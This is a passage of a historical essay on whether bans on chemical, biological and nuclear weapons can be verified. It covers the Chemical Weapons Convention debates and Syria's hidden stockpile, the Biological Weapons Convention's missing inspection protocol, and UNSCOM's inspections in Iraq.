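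Schlesinger read out a letter from Dick Cheney, another former defence secretary. Cheney thought the technology was too widespread and secret programmes "too easily concealed". He expected the governments that mattered most to cheat even if they joined, and feared the treaty would make Americans complacent.

Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, testified in favour that afternoon. She conceded that the treaty would not remove every danger, but predicted that it would make chemical weapons harder for hostile states and terrorists to acquire and hide. A week later Fred Webber, who led the main American chemical industry association, told the committee that his members could accept the inspections. Rumsfeld had already countered this argument by saying that small companies, unlike large ones, do not cope well with regulation.

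Supporters and opponents of the treaty disagreed less about the facts than about what to conclude from them. Helms quoted James Woolsey, who as CIA director had told the committee in 1994 that he could not promise "high confidence in our ability to detect noncompliance, especially on a small scale". Many supporters agreed. Kenneth Adelman, a former head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that standards that some countries violate are better than none, and Rumsfeld called this the most persuasive case for the treaty. But Schlesinger quoted a promise by supporters to give children "broad protection against the threat of chemical attacks", which was far more than inspectors could deliver.

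The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. The next year Congress, worried about American secrets, weakened inspections in the United States. The law it passed lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples to laboratories abroad.

### Seventy-two thousand tonnes

Eight countries declared chemical weapons to the OPCW, with a total of about 72,300 tonnes of agent. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. Inspectors lived at or near the destruction plants, counted what went in and watched it being destroyed. The United States destroyed its last chemical munition in July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles.

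The U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-33* noted that the treaty allowed ten years to destroy chemical weapons stockpiles. Russia took 20 years and the United States took 26, mainly because of cost and disputes over safety and the environment. Both governments were open about the delays.

Some abandoned chemical weapons still have to be destroyed. In November 2025 Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, reported that China and Japan had recovered about 171,000 chemical weapons that Japanese forces had abandoned in China in the 1930s and 1940s. Inspectors had verified the destruction of about 134,000 of them. Both figures come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025).

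The destruction of the declared stocks contradicted several predictions. In 1996, Cheney, Rumsfeld, Weinberger and dozens of other former officials wrote to the Senate that Russia was "unlikely to ratify" the treaty, at least without billions in American aid. Russia ratified it in November 1997 and finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017, with substantial but smaller American aid. Helms had predicted that the treaty would not affect Libya, Syria, Iraq or North Korea. All except North Korea joined and gave up the weapons they declared, though more because of war, sanctions or the threat of force than because of the treaty's appeal.

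The factory inspections also went better than the sceptics had feared. In *Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002), the OPCW's Ron Manley counted more than 1,200 inspections of all kinds in the first five years and called the system a resounding success, though he mentioned problems with the declarations required from companies. By 2007 inspectors had visited commercial plants more than 1,100 times, and openDemocracy judged that the inspections had met their objectives without overburdening companies. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025 and 210 for 2026. At about that rate, with fewer during the pandemic, the total number of industry inspections has probably passed 4,000.

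Roughly 5,000 plants are open to routine inspection, so at 200 inspections a year the average plant would wait 25 years for one. Inspectors visit the riskiest plants more often. These inspections can deter a company or government from misusing a declared plant, but they show little about undeclared sites.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

Challenge inspections were meant to cover those other places. Any member may demand one at any site in another member state, and the host gets 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, according to the British government's *CWC inspection guide* (2001). The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours by the three-quarters vote that worried Schlesinger. The host can negotiate the site's boundary, but it must let the team inside within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. The inspection may last up to 84 hours.

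No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, yet neither asked for inspectors. Tucker suggested several reasons, including the politics of singling out a country, the risk of exposing intelligence sources and the fear of a challenge in return. A failed inspection might also appear to clear a guilty state. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find filled munitions, and expected them to find at best a pattern of discrepancies that pointed to a violation.

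The OPCW cannot order a challenge inspection on its own initiative. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, the OPCW has instead handled a range of compliance problems with milder means, from informal clarification to technical help. These may work well with governments that are careless or short of money, but they are a poor substitute for a challenge inspection when a government is lying.

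No member has used its right to request a challenge inspection in almost three decades, though Washington and Moscow had argued over that right for years. In 1997, both sides expected more from these inspections. Schlesinger's warning of espionage remains untested because no foreign team has ever used the procedure against an American company. The supporters' claim that it would deter cheats also remains untested.

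### Nerve agents in Salisbury

In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. He and his daughter survived, but a British woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July 2018 after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. OPCW laboratories confirmed the British finding that the poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents first developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied any involvement.

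Britain asked the OPCW to help identify the poison but did not request a challenge inspection in Russia. In 2019 the member states added Novichok agents to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals. The next year, when the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill, the OPCW found that his blood contained a related nerve agent that was not on the extended list. Russia again denied responsibility.

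Rumsfeld and Helms were right to warn in 1997 about new Russian nerve agents. Neither routine inspections nor the destruction of 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons had uncovered the source of the poison. The attacks do not show that Russia kept a large stock, since each needed only a tiny amount. The killing of the North Korean leader's half-brother with the nerve agent VX at a Malaysian airport in 2017 also needed only a tiny amount. Laboratories can usually identify a poison after an attack, but inspectors are unlikely to find such small amounts beforehand.

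### Syria's false declaration

Syria is the best test of the convention, because inspectors doubted its declaration for years and could later search the country with a new government's help. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention a few weeks later and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries removed and destroyed them, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

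Inspectors soon found inconsistencies in Syria's declaration. From 2014 they raised 26 issues with the Syrian government, and 19 were still open in May 2026. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the open issues involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

The attacks also continued. OPCW investigators, working with the UN in some cases, held Syrian government forces responsible for several. These included sarin attacks in Ltamenah in March 2017 and Khan Shaykhun that April, and a chlorine attack in Douma in 2018. The investigators blamed the Islamic State group for some other attacks. Assad's government and Russia rejected the findings against Syria.

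Weinberger had predicted that a veto would protect a guilty permanent member of the Security Council. In November 2017 Russia used its veto to protect its ally Syria, which ended the OPCW's joint investigation with the UN. The United States had bombed a Syrian air base that April, and it struck again in 2018 with Britain and France. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites connected with the Ltamenah attacks. The Syrian Network for Human Rights recounts that Syria did neither, and that the member states suspended some of its rights in April 2021. Syria still did not make a complete declaration after the suspension.

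So the 1996 letter wrongly claimed that authoritarian regimes "can be confident that their violations will be undetectable". Within about a year, inspectors found that the declaration was false, and investigators traced several attacks to the government. But inspectors could not find the hidden weapons, and the members could not force Assad to hand them over.

### What inspectors found after Assad

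Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. Two months later Arias became the first head of the OPCW to visit Syria, and a member of the team that identifies attackers, set up in 2018, entered the country for the first time. By November 2025 inspectors had visited 19 sites, 15 of them never declared. Interviews and documents confirmed that Assad's officials had deliberately left important parts of the programme out of their declarations.

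The OPCW now had information that more than 100 sites might have been involved, in addition to the 26 Syria had declared. Samples from buried, decaying barrels contained chemical warfare agents. In January 2026 inspectors visited a site near Aleppo and learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from it. War in the region forced them to leave in March.

They returned and in May found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The bombs were the type used in Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets the type used in Ghouta, according to Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the findings "a momentous discovery" in a briefing reported by UN Geneva (2026).

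The finds were in northern coastal and central areas. Six months earlier Arias had told member states that he expected to find undeclared parts of the programme at suspected sites in the north-west. This suggests that inspectors had lacked access and security more than information. It also makes the failure to use a challenge inspection seem like a missed opportunity, although Assad could have moved the weapons or obstructed inspectors during the war.

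Syria has since amended its declaration to include another production facility, two storage sites, an ingredient of nerve agents and a number of empty munitions, according to Hammoud (2026) of the state news agency, in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*. The empty munitions do not by themselves show how much poison Assad kept. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. President Ahmad al-Sharaa told the UN in September that his country had regained its full rights in the OPCW.

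Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported on 25 November that the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, saw "important progress". The next day, the Syrian agency's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) announced the destruction of a first chemical missile.

The full extent of the programme may never be known. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not expect a "100-percent accurate" declaration, partly because Israel bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. It also quotes a French warning that the world is "only just beginning" to see what Assad hid. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Libya, where a new government declared chemical weapons in 2011 that Muammar Gaddafi had concealed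 for years after joining the convention.

The claim that nobody could verify a chemical weapons ban was overstated for declared weapons and factories, but it has held up for small hidden stocks. In both Syria and Libya, these came to light only after the government fell. Whether that makes the convention a failure depends on the standard. Assad's hidden weapons posed little military threat to the United States, whose security the senators were debating in 1997, but they could still kill civilians in Syrian towns.

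## The biological weapons ban that was left without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. Unlike the later Chemical Weapons Convention, it provides for no inspectors, so each member has to find out for itself whether the others obey. Governments chose this arrangement deliberately. *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023) quotes a document from the treaty's first review conference saying that members had expected to rely on national means of verification "from the very beginning".

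### An unverified ban or none

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but governments could still make and keep them. In 1968 Britain suggested a separate treaty on biological weapons in a working paper. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) traces one article of the later convention to that paper. On 10 July 1969 Fred Mulley, the British disarmament minister, presented a full draft treaty in Geneva. According to Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*, it would have banned production and possession as well as use.

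The same day, Mulley told the conference that verification in the usual sense was "simply not possible in the field of biological warfare". He argued that medical laboratories generally need the same agents as a weapons programme, and that a country could secretly produce a militarily significant amount in a building no bigger than a large garage.

R. C. Hope-Jones, a diplomat who had helped write the draft treaty, explained in a letter from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1969) that Britain preferred an unverified ban to no ban at all. He was writing to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the US government. Hope-Jones said it was "obviously out of the question" to verify that nobody anywhere was doing anything illegal. He thought it would be much easier to investigate a charge that particular people were doing a particular thing in a particular place, though they might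 destroy the evidence before anyone arrived.

Hope-Jones had more faith in investigations of actual use, because the pattern of cases might reveal what had happened. The British draft provided for such investigations and protected them from a veto in the UN Security Council. He expected this to deter governments from using the weapons, and he saw little reason for a government to risk making weapons it could not safely use.

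His reasoning depended on the belief that biological weapons had little military value. Hope-Jones could not imagine the superpowers using them against each other, since they had "far more effective ways of committing suicide". He worried more about countries without nuclear weapons, which might want a "poor man's bomb". A US government study that November, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), also found limits to their military value. The weapons act too slowly for most battlefield uses, and an army cannot easily confine their effects to a target.

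Meselson forwarded the letter to James Russell Wiggins, a former American ambassador to the UN, who was not persuaded. The United States had repeatedly refused to ban underground nuclear tests without a satisfactory way to detect them. Wiggins (1969) thought the country would be in a "very curious and contradictory predicament" if it now signed a germ warfare ban that nobody could enforce. The two positions are consistent only if secret nuclear tests would bring a real advantage and secret biological weapons would not.

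President Nixon acted on that assumption. On 25 November 1969 he renounced biological weapons and agreed to dispose of the American stockpile. His *National Security Decision Memo* (1969) told officials to prepare proposals on the British draft and told the director of the CIA to review American intelligence on other countries' programmes.

The text that negotiators completed in 1971 was weaker than the British draft. According to Feakes, who heads the treaty's support unit at the UN, the final text dropped the provision for investigating alleged use, the one kind of inquiry that Hope-Jones had thought might be conclusive. A member with a complaint could take it to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Some governments refused to join because of such gaps. The treaty took effect on 26 March 1975.

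### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose civilian work on vaccines and medicines served as cover. The army also kept its own laboratories. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat manager who later moved to the United States, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation.

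Western intelligence agencies suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they did not grasp its size until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The Foreign Office had misjudged Moscow, which still considered biological weapons worth an enormous effort and the risk of getting caught, even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads.

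### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, fell ill with anthrax, and dozens died. The army had a closed microbiology facility in the city. In March 1980, while the first review conference was meeting in Geneva, the US government asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials replied that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals.

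Anthrax occurs among livestock in the region, so the story could have been true. Soviet doctors presented it in detail to American scientists in 1988, and Meselson was among those who found it plausible. American intelligence agencies still believed that the army's facility had caused the outbreak. Neither side could prove its case without access to the city.

In May 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin told a newspaper that military work had caused the 1979 outbreak in Sverdlovsk. He had led the Communist Party in the region at the time, so he was well placed to know, but he offered no details that outsiders could check.

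Meselson took a team to the city that June and returned in 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept their notes and tissue samples from 42 autopsies, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the disease. The team also had an official list of the dead, and interviewed survivors and relatives about where each patient had lived and worked in early April 1979.

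Meselson and his colleagues published the results in *Science* in November 1994. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. Their map showed that most of the patients had been in a narrow zone during the day. The zone ran from the military facility to the southern edge of the city, about four kilometres away. Some had entered it only to attend military reserve classes. Farther south, along the same line, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages, the most distant about 50 kilometres from the facility. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill.

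Contaminated meat would not have infected people and animals along a line that followed the wind, so the team concluded that the facility had accidentally released the anthrax into the air. Hope-Jones had told Meselson 25 years earlier that the pattern of a disease might settle such a question, and he was right. But the team got its answer 15 years after the outbreak, and only because the Soviet Union had collapsed. A map of victims also could not show how large the weapons programme was or where else it operated.

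### "Yellow rain"

American officials had been right about Sverdlovsk, but around the same time they made another charge on much weaker evidence. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos, many of them from the Hmong minority, had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that fell like rain and made people ill. Haig's physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia on which an American laboratory had found fungal toxins. In March 1982 the State Department reported that the Soviet Union and its allies had killed more than 10,000 people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan with toxins and other chemicals.

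Scientists who examined samples of the yellow spots found that they were mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to the poison. Meselson and several colleagues, including the bee specialist Thomas Seeley, offered the simpler explanation that the spots were bee feces. The pollen came from local plants, and the grains were empty, as they are after bees digest them. Wild honeybees in Southeast Asia leave their nests in large groups to defecate, and Seeley and Meselson were caught in one of these showers in Thailand in 1984. Chinese scientists had published the same explanation in 1977, after a yellow rain alarmed villagers in Jiangsu province.

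The toxin evidence did not hold up well either. The US Army's own laboratory tested dozens of samples and found no toxins, and in 1986 the British government said its defence laboratory had found none. American officials who went back to the refugees between 1983 and 1985 found that much of the earlier testimony was hearsay or unreliable.

The charge of toxin warfare was very probably a false alarm, although the US government has never withdrawn it. Defenders of the charge reply that bee droppings may explain the spots but not the deaths, and that some laboratories found toxins in the blood or urine of people who said they had been attacked. Other laboratories could not confirm the toxins, which also occur naturally in mouldy food. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer, who reanalysed government files in 2007, concluded that the evidence as a whole fitted deliberate attacks better than natural causes.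 Some refugees may well have suffered from other chemicals, as well as from war and disease.

A UN team sent to investigate could not enter Laos or Cambodia, and it reported in 1982 that it could neither prove nor dismiss the allegations. Over the next few years, UN members worked out a procedure for the secretary-general to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The Trench records that the Security Council and the General Assembly endorsed it in 1988. The procedure restored part of what the British draft had contained in 1969, though it covers only use, not production.

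The US government was right about Sverdlovsk and probably wrong about yellow rain. Meselson at first believed the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk too readily, but he later did more than anyone to correct both mistakes. In each case, the evidence that mattered came from people who examined samples or visited the area, and political distrust of Moscow was a poor basis for judgment.

### Twenty-one measures

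In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to exchange information every year on matters such as their high-security laboratories. Many sent none. In 1991 they added a declaration of past weapons programmes. Russia admitted in its declaration the following year that offensive work had continued until March 1992. Also in 1991, the members asked a group of government experts to study verification "from a scientific and technical standpoint".

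In 1992 and 1993 this group, known as VEREX, examined the strengths and weaknesses of 21 possible measures. Inspectors or analysts could carry out 12 of them from outside a site, such as reading scientific publications and taking satellite photographs. The other nine were done on site and included interviewing staff, checking a laboratory's accounts and stationing monitors there permanently.

No single measure could reliably identify a weapons programme. The Dutch delegation remarked in 1992 that nobody was naive enough to expect a notice board announcing a centre for biological weapons. VEREX concluded that some measures, especially in combination, could strengthen the treaty and give members more confidence in each other. Revill (2023), in *Verifying the BWC*, thinks this may still be true.

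An example with invented numbers shows how combining inspection methods can reduce false suspicions. Suppose that one of 500 laboratories is secretly working on weapons, and that an inspection method raises suspicion at 80 per cent of guilty laboratories and 5 per cent of innocent ones. If inspectors visit all 500, they will suspect about 25 innocent laboratories and probably the guilty one. If they then apply a second, independent method with the same error rates, only one or two innocent laboratories will remain under suspicion, but the chance of still suspecting the guilty one will fall to 64 per cent. In practice the methods would not be fully independent. A laboratory that develops defences against biological weapons may look suspicious by every measure, because its permitted work resembles the forbidden kind.

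In 1994 the members accepted the VEREX report and opened talks on a legally binding protocol. By 2001 the draft contained 23 articles and about 1,100 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. That spring the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text.

Tóth's text proposed a system like the one for chemical weapons. Each member would declare its most relevant laboratories and factories every year. Inspectors would visit some of these, chosen at random, to check the declarations. If one member accused another of a violation, a team could investigate the suspected site or a suspicious outbreak of disease. A new organisation would run the system. Revill reports that the planners envisaged about 250 staff, some 100 visits and inspections a year, and an annual budget of $30 million ($53 million in 2023 prices). In 2023 the treaty's support unit had four people,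 and the unit and the treaty's meetings together cost about $2.1 million.

### The American refusal

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that no amendments would make it acceptable. He argued mainly that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance. He said that too many ordinary laboratories could do forbidden work, that a cheating government would hide its weapons somewhere it had not declared, and that finding nothing at a declared site would prove little. He thought the traditional approach to arms control did not suit biological weapons.

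Mahley also thought the protocol would do harm, because foreign inspectors might learn commercial secrets or discover weaknesses in American defences against biological weapons, and because some countries would use the agreement to attack Western controls on exports of sensitive equipment. The American drug industry also worried about secrets and opposed routine visits. Large chemical companies, by contrast, had helped work out the inspection rules for chemical weapons.

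Supporters of the protocol mostly conceded that it could not guarantee detection, but they thought it would make cheating harder and riskier. A government planning a large programme would want to use its best laboratories and most experienced staff, as the Soviet Union had done with Biopreparat. If inspectors could visit those laboratories, the government would have to build hidden ones and explain why its specialists had disappeared from the open ones. An inconsistent declaration would also give other members a specific question to ask. In a case like Sverdlovsk, a member could have demanded an investigation within weeks, although the accused government might have obstructed it.

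Supporters answered concerns about secrets by pointing to managed access, which the chemical inspectors already used. They also complained that American negotiators had themselves insisted on several of the limits that weakened the draft. Barbara Rosenberg, who led a group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, noted that Reagan, the elder Bush and Clinton had all supported strengthening the treaty (Rosenberg, in *US Policy and the BWC Protocol*). The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, blamed the deadlock on the new administration's "implacable opposition" to anything legally binding.

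The American refusal was decisive, but the protocol might have failed without it. Feakes recalls that some members opposed Tóth's text even as a basis for further talks and that many others wanted changes. After Mahley's announcement, the delegations could not agree on a report on their work. In December the United States tried to end the group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference.

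That autumn someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI later blamed a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory, who killed himself before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, the attack partly supports the sceptics, because routine visits to a permitted laboratory are unlikely to stop one employee from misusing a small amount of anthrax. But the protocol was meant to uncover government programmes, which are much larger.

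### An AI proposal without a plan

Verification stayed off the treaty's formal agenda for two decades. In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and told it to discuss compliance and verification, among other subjects.

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, saw the speech mainly as a political opening, because Washington had resisted such proposals for decades. He found experts divided over how useful AI would be, but none who thought it could fill the gap in the treaty by itself. Some increasingly believe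 that true verification may be impossible, for much the same reason that Mulley gave in 1969.

AI could help analysts search scientific papers, trade records and national declarations for inconsistencies, but it would miss a programme that left no trace in the data, and it could not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI cannot create a verification system that the members have not agreed to.

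The White House published no plan. On 15 December 2025 the United States held a lunchtime event in Geneva called *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025). Its main speaker, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secret nuclear testing less than two months later. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and detect outbreaks early, and that it might "possibly support eventual verification measures". He mentioned verification again only in his closing paragraph, without referring to AI. The Americans submitted no working paper and avoided an activist's questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep it trustworthy.

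The working group has moved further than the American proposal, though slowly. By February 2026 its members had agreed that the 2027 review conference should create another group, open to every member, to work on compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a dispute over what that group should cover. The United States wanted it to cover only the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Other members wanted it to cover more of the treaty, in some cases including its promise of peaceful scientific cooperation, which poorer countries have long accused richer ones of neglecting.

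In August the United States also raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Members had used the phrase in 2022, when they agreed to consider "possible" legally-binding measures. Iran and Russia had raised the main objections to the draft report as a whole in recent sessions. The working group decides by consensus, so any one of these three countries can block the report.

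By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, but they can withdraw their consent to any part if they do not agree on the whole. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if the group reaches an agreement, it will be an agreement to keep discussing verification.

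### Cheating that no inspector looked for

Sceptics often cite the Soviet programme as proof that a biological weapons ban cannot be verified. Spring, the Heritage Foundation analyst who opposed the nuclear test ban in 1999, called the convention "unverifiable" and wrote that the lack of verification had let the Soviet Union violate it "at will". The second statement is largely true, but it does not establish the first, because the treaty had no inspectors and Moscow only had to hide its programme from satellites and spies.

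A few visits came close to a test of verification. In January 1991, guided by what Pasechnik had told them, American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors saw equipment and buildings that made little sense for civilian work and left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme. In September 1992, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to allow visits to one another's sites. Teams went to several civilian facilities over the next two years, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them, and the arrangement broke down. In 1999, Spring still cited official American suspicions that the programme was continuing.

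The 1991 visits are evidence against the claim that inspectors could learn nothing useful from a laboratory that also does legitimate work. They are weaker evidence that the protocol would have worked, because the visitors had a defector's help and were looking at some of the largest facilities of their kind in the world. Random visits might have missed what they found. A programme in a large garage, Mulley's example, would be much harder to find than Biopreparat, and nobody has shown how routine inspection could find one.

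Mulley's claim has therefore held up for small, hidden production. If it also meant that inspectors could not expose a programme on the Soviet scale, it was probably overstated. The American prediction of 2001 that the protocol would not deter or catch cheats has never been tested, nor has the opposite prediction by the protocol's supporters. UN inspectors did uncover a biological programme in Iraq in the 1990s, but they had much wider powers than the protocol would have given inspectors.

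Since 2001, commercial satellite pictures have become much sharper, and investigators have gained better ways of tracing where a germ came from. But there is also more to watch. Revill cites a count of 51 laboratories operating at the highest level of biological safety, about half of them smaller than a tennis court, and far more at lower levels. He still sees "a yawning gap" between what is technically feasible and what is politically possible.

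Many other arms control agreements also lack inspectors. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 agreements since 1817 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight at all. They blame a lack of political will for the protocol's failure in 2001. That explains part of it, but the American negotiators also made a technical argument, which the protocol's supporters never had a chance to refute in practice.

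Hope-Jones's preference for an unverified ban over none is easier to defend than his confidence that it would deter governments from making the weapons. CBW Events, whose reports come from a long-time observer of the talks, gives the treaty much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. The treaty made such weapons illegitimate, and Moscow felt obliged to lie about its own. It is hard to say how many other governments the treaty deterred, because a government that gave up the idea would look the same from outside as one that hid its programme well.

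## Iraq's weapons programmes and the dispute over whether inspectors could find them

The biological weapons ban never got its own inspectors, but from 1991 UN inspectors with sweeping powers looked for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons in Iraq. After the 2003 invasion, a large American-led team searched the country for the same weapons, so the inspectors' reports can be checked against what that team found. Few disputes about verification have been tested so thoroughly. Earlier inspectors in Iraq, who had very limited powers, had missed a huge secret programme.

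### A quarter of Tuwaitha

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Twice a year the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks members' declarations of nuclear material, sent inspectors to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Thome (1992), who later served on the agency's special team for Iraq, recalled that the inspectors mainly visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage building. These facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site.

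Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists had started work on nuclear weapons. According to an oral history from PNNL, an American government laboratory, every part of the secret programme began there, at a site the inspectors knew well. The Washington Institute reports that the programme had about 20,000 staff and cost $10 billion to $15 billion.

The inspectors were checking that declared material stayed in peaceful use, as their agreement with Iraq required. The IAEA later blamed "the whole community" for not recognising that verification must also include looking for activities a state has kept secret.

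Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place until it did. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), ran the rest. Iraq at first declared only the nuclear material it had already reported. Inspectors then found equipment for enriching uranium at military camps, where guards repeatedly refused to let them in. According to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors who were held up at a front gate photographed a convoy leaving by the back while Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

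The Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* argued that inspectors uncovered the programme only because defeat had forced Iraq to let them in. This was a fair criticism of the ordinary system, which gave inspectors little chance of searching a country that had not recently lost a war.

The IAEA's governing board responded in February 1992 by urging the agency to make full use of its existing rights, including special inspections, which can extend to undeclared places. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report more and give inspectors wider access, including to some non-nuclear buildings next to declared facilities. Baker notes that the protocol also makes investigating a suspect site much easier politically. His finding of no known major failures applies to this stronger system, not to the one that failed in Iraq.

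### Thirty-nine tonnes for the hospitals

UNSCOM found the biological programme largely by comparing what Iraq had bought with how it had used it. Iraq said it had only ever done basic military research, with ten staff who had produced ten papers. But in 1988 it had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospital tests and that somebody had ordered too much by mistake.

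UNSCOM examined this explanation in an April 1995 report, published as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of such media a year. At that rate, the 1988 shipment would have lasted almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four to five years. It also came in far larger packages than hospitals use and did not include the types they need most often.

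Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the growth medium still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots. Nobody had tried to resupply the hospitals afterwards, although plenty of medium was left. Iraq produced documents to support its account and then admitted that it had "recreated" them. UNSCOM also learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which made it hard to believe that the medium came from a single mistaken order.

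The missing 17 tonnes of medium proved that Iraq's explanation was false but did not show what had happened to them, so in April UNSCOM wrote only of a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of the medium to produce biological agents. UNSCOM had other reasons for suspicion, including a factory that Iraq had built in great secrecy and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, interviews with more than 50 Iraqis.

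On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for an offensive programme, but denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, left for Jordan, where he received asylum. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Iraqi officials blamed Kamel for the concealment and directed the inspectors to his farm, where a locked chicken house held more than half a million pages of documents.

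The inspectors had therefore worked out that the programme existed before anyone defected, but they learned its full extent only afterwards. The new information also showed that they had been too confident about other weapons. In April UNSCOM had described its accounting of Iraq's past missile programmes as "essentially completed". In October it said, in another United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), that it had no firm basis for a reliable count. Iraq had overstated the number of missiles it destroyed in 1991, claiming 89 instead of 83, partly to hide that it had been making its own engines. It had also concealed most of its work on the nerve agent VX.

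### Cheney's case against inspectors

The UN withdrew its inspectors in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq did not let inspectors back for almost four years. By the summer of 2002 the Bush administration was considering an invasion, and many people wanted inspectors to return first. On 26 August Vice President Dick Cheney told a veterans' convention in Nashville that sending inspectors back would be a mistake.

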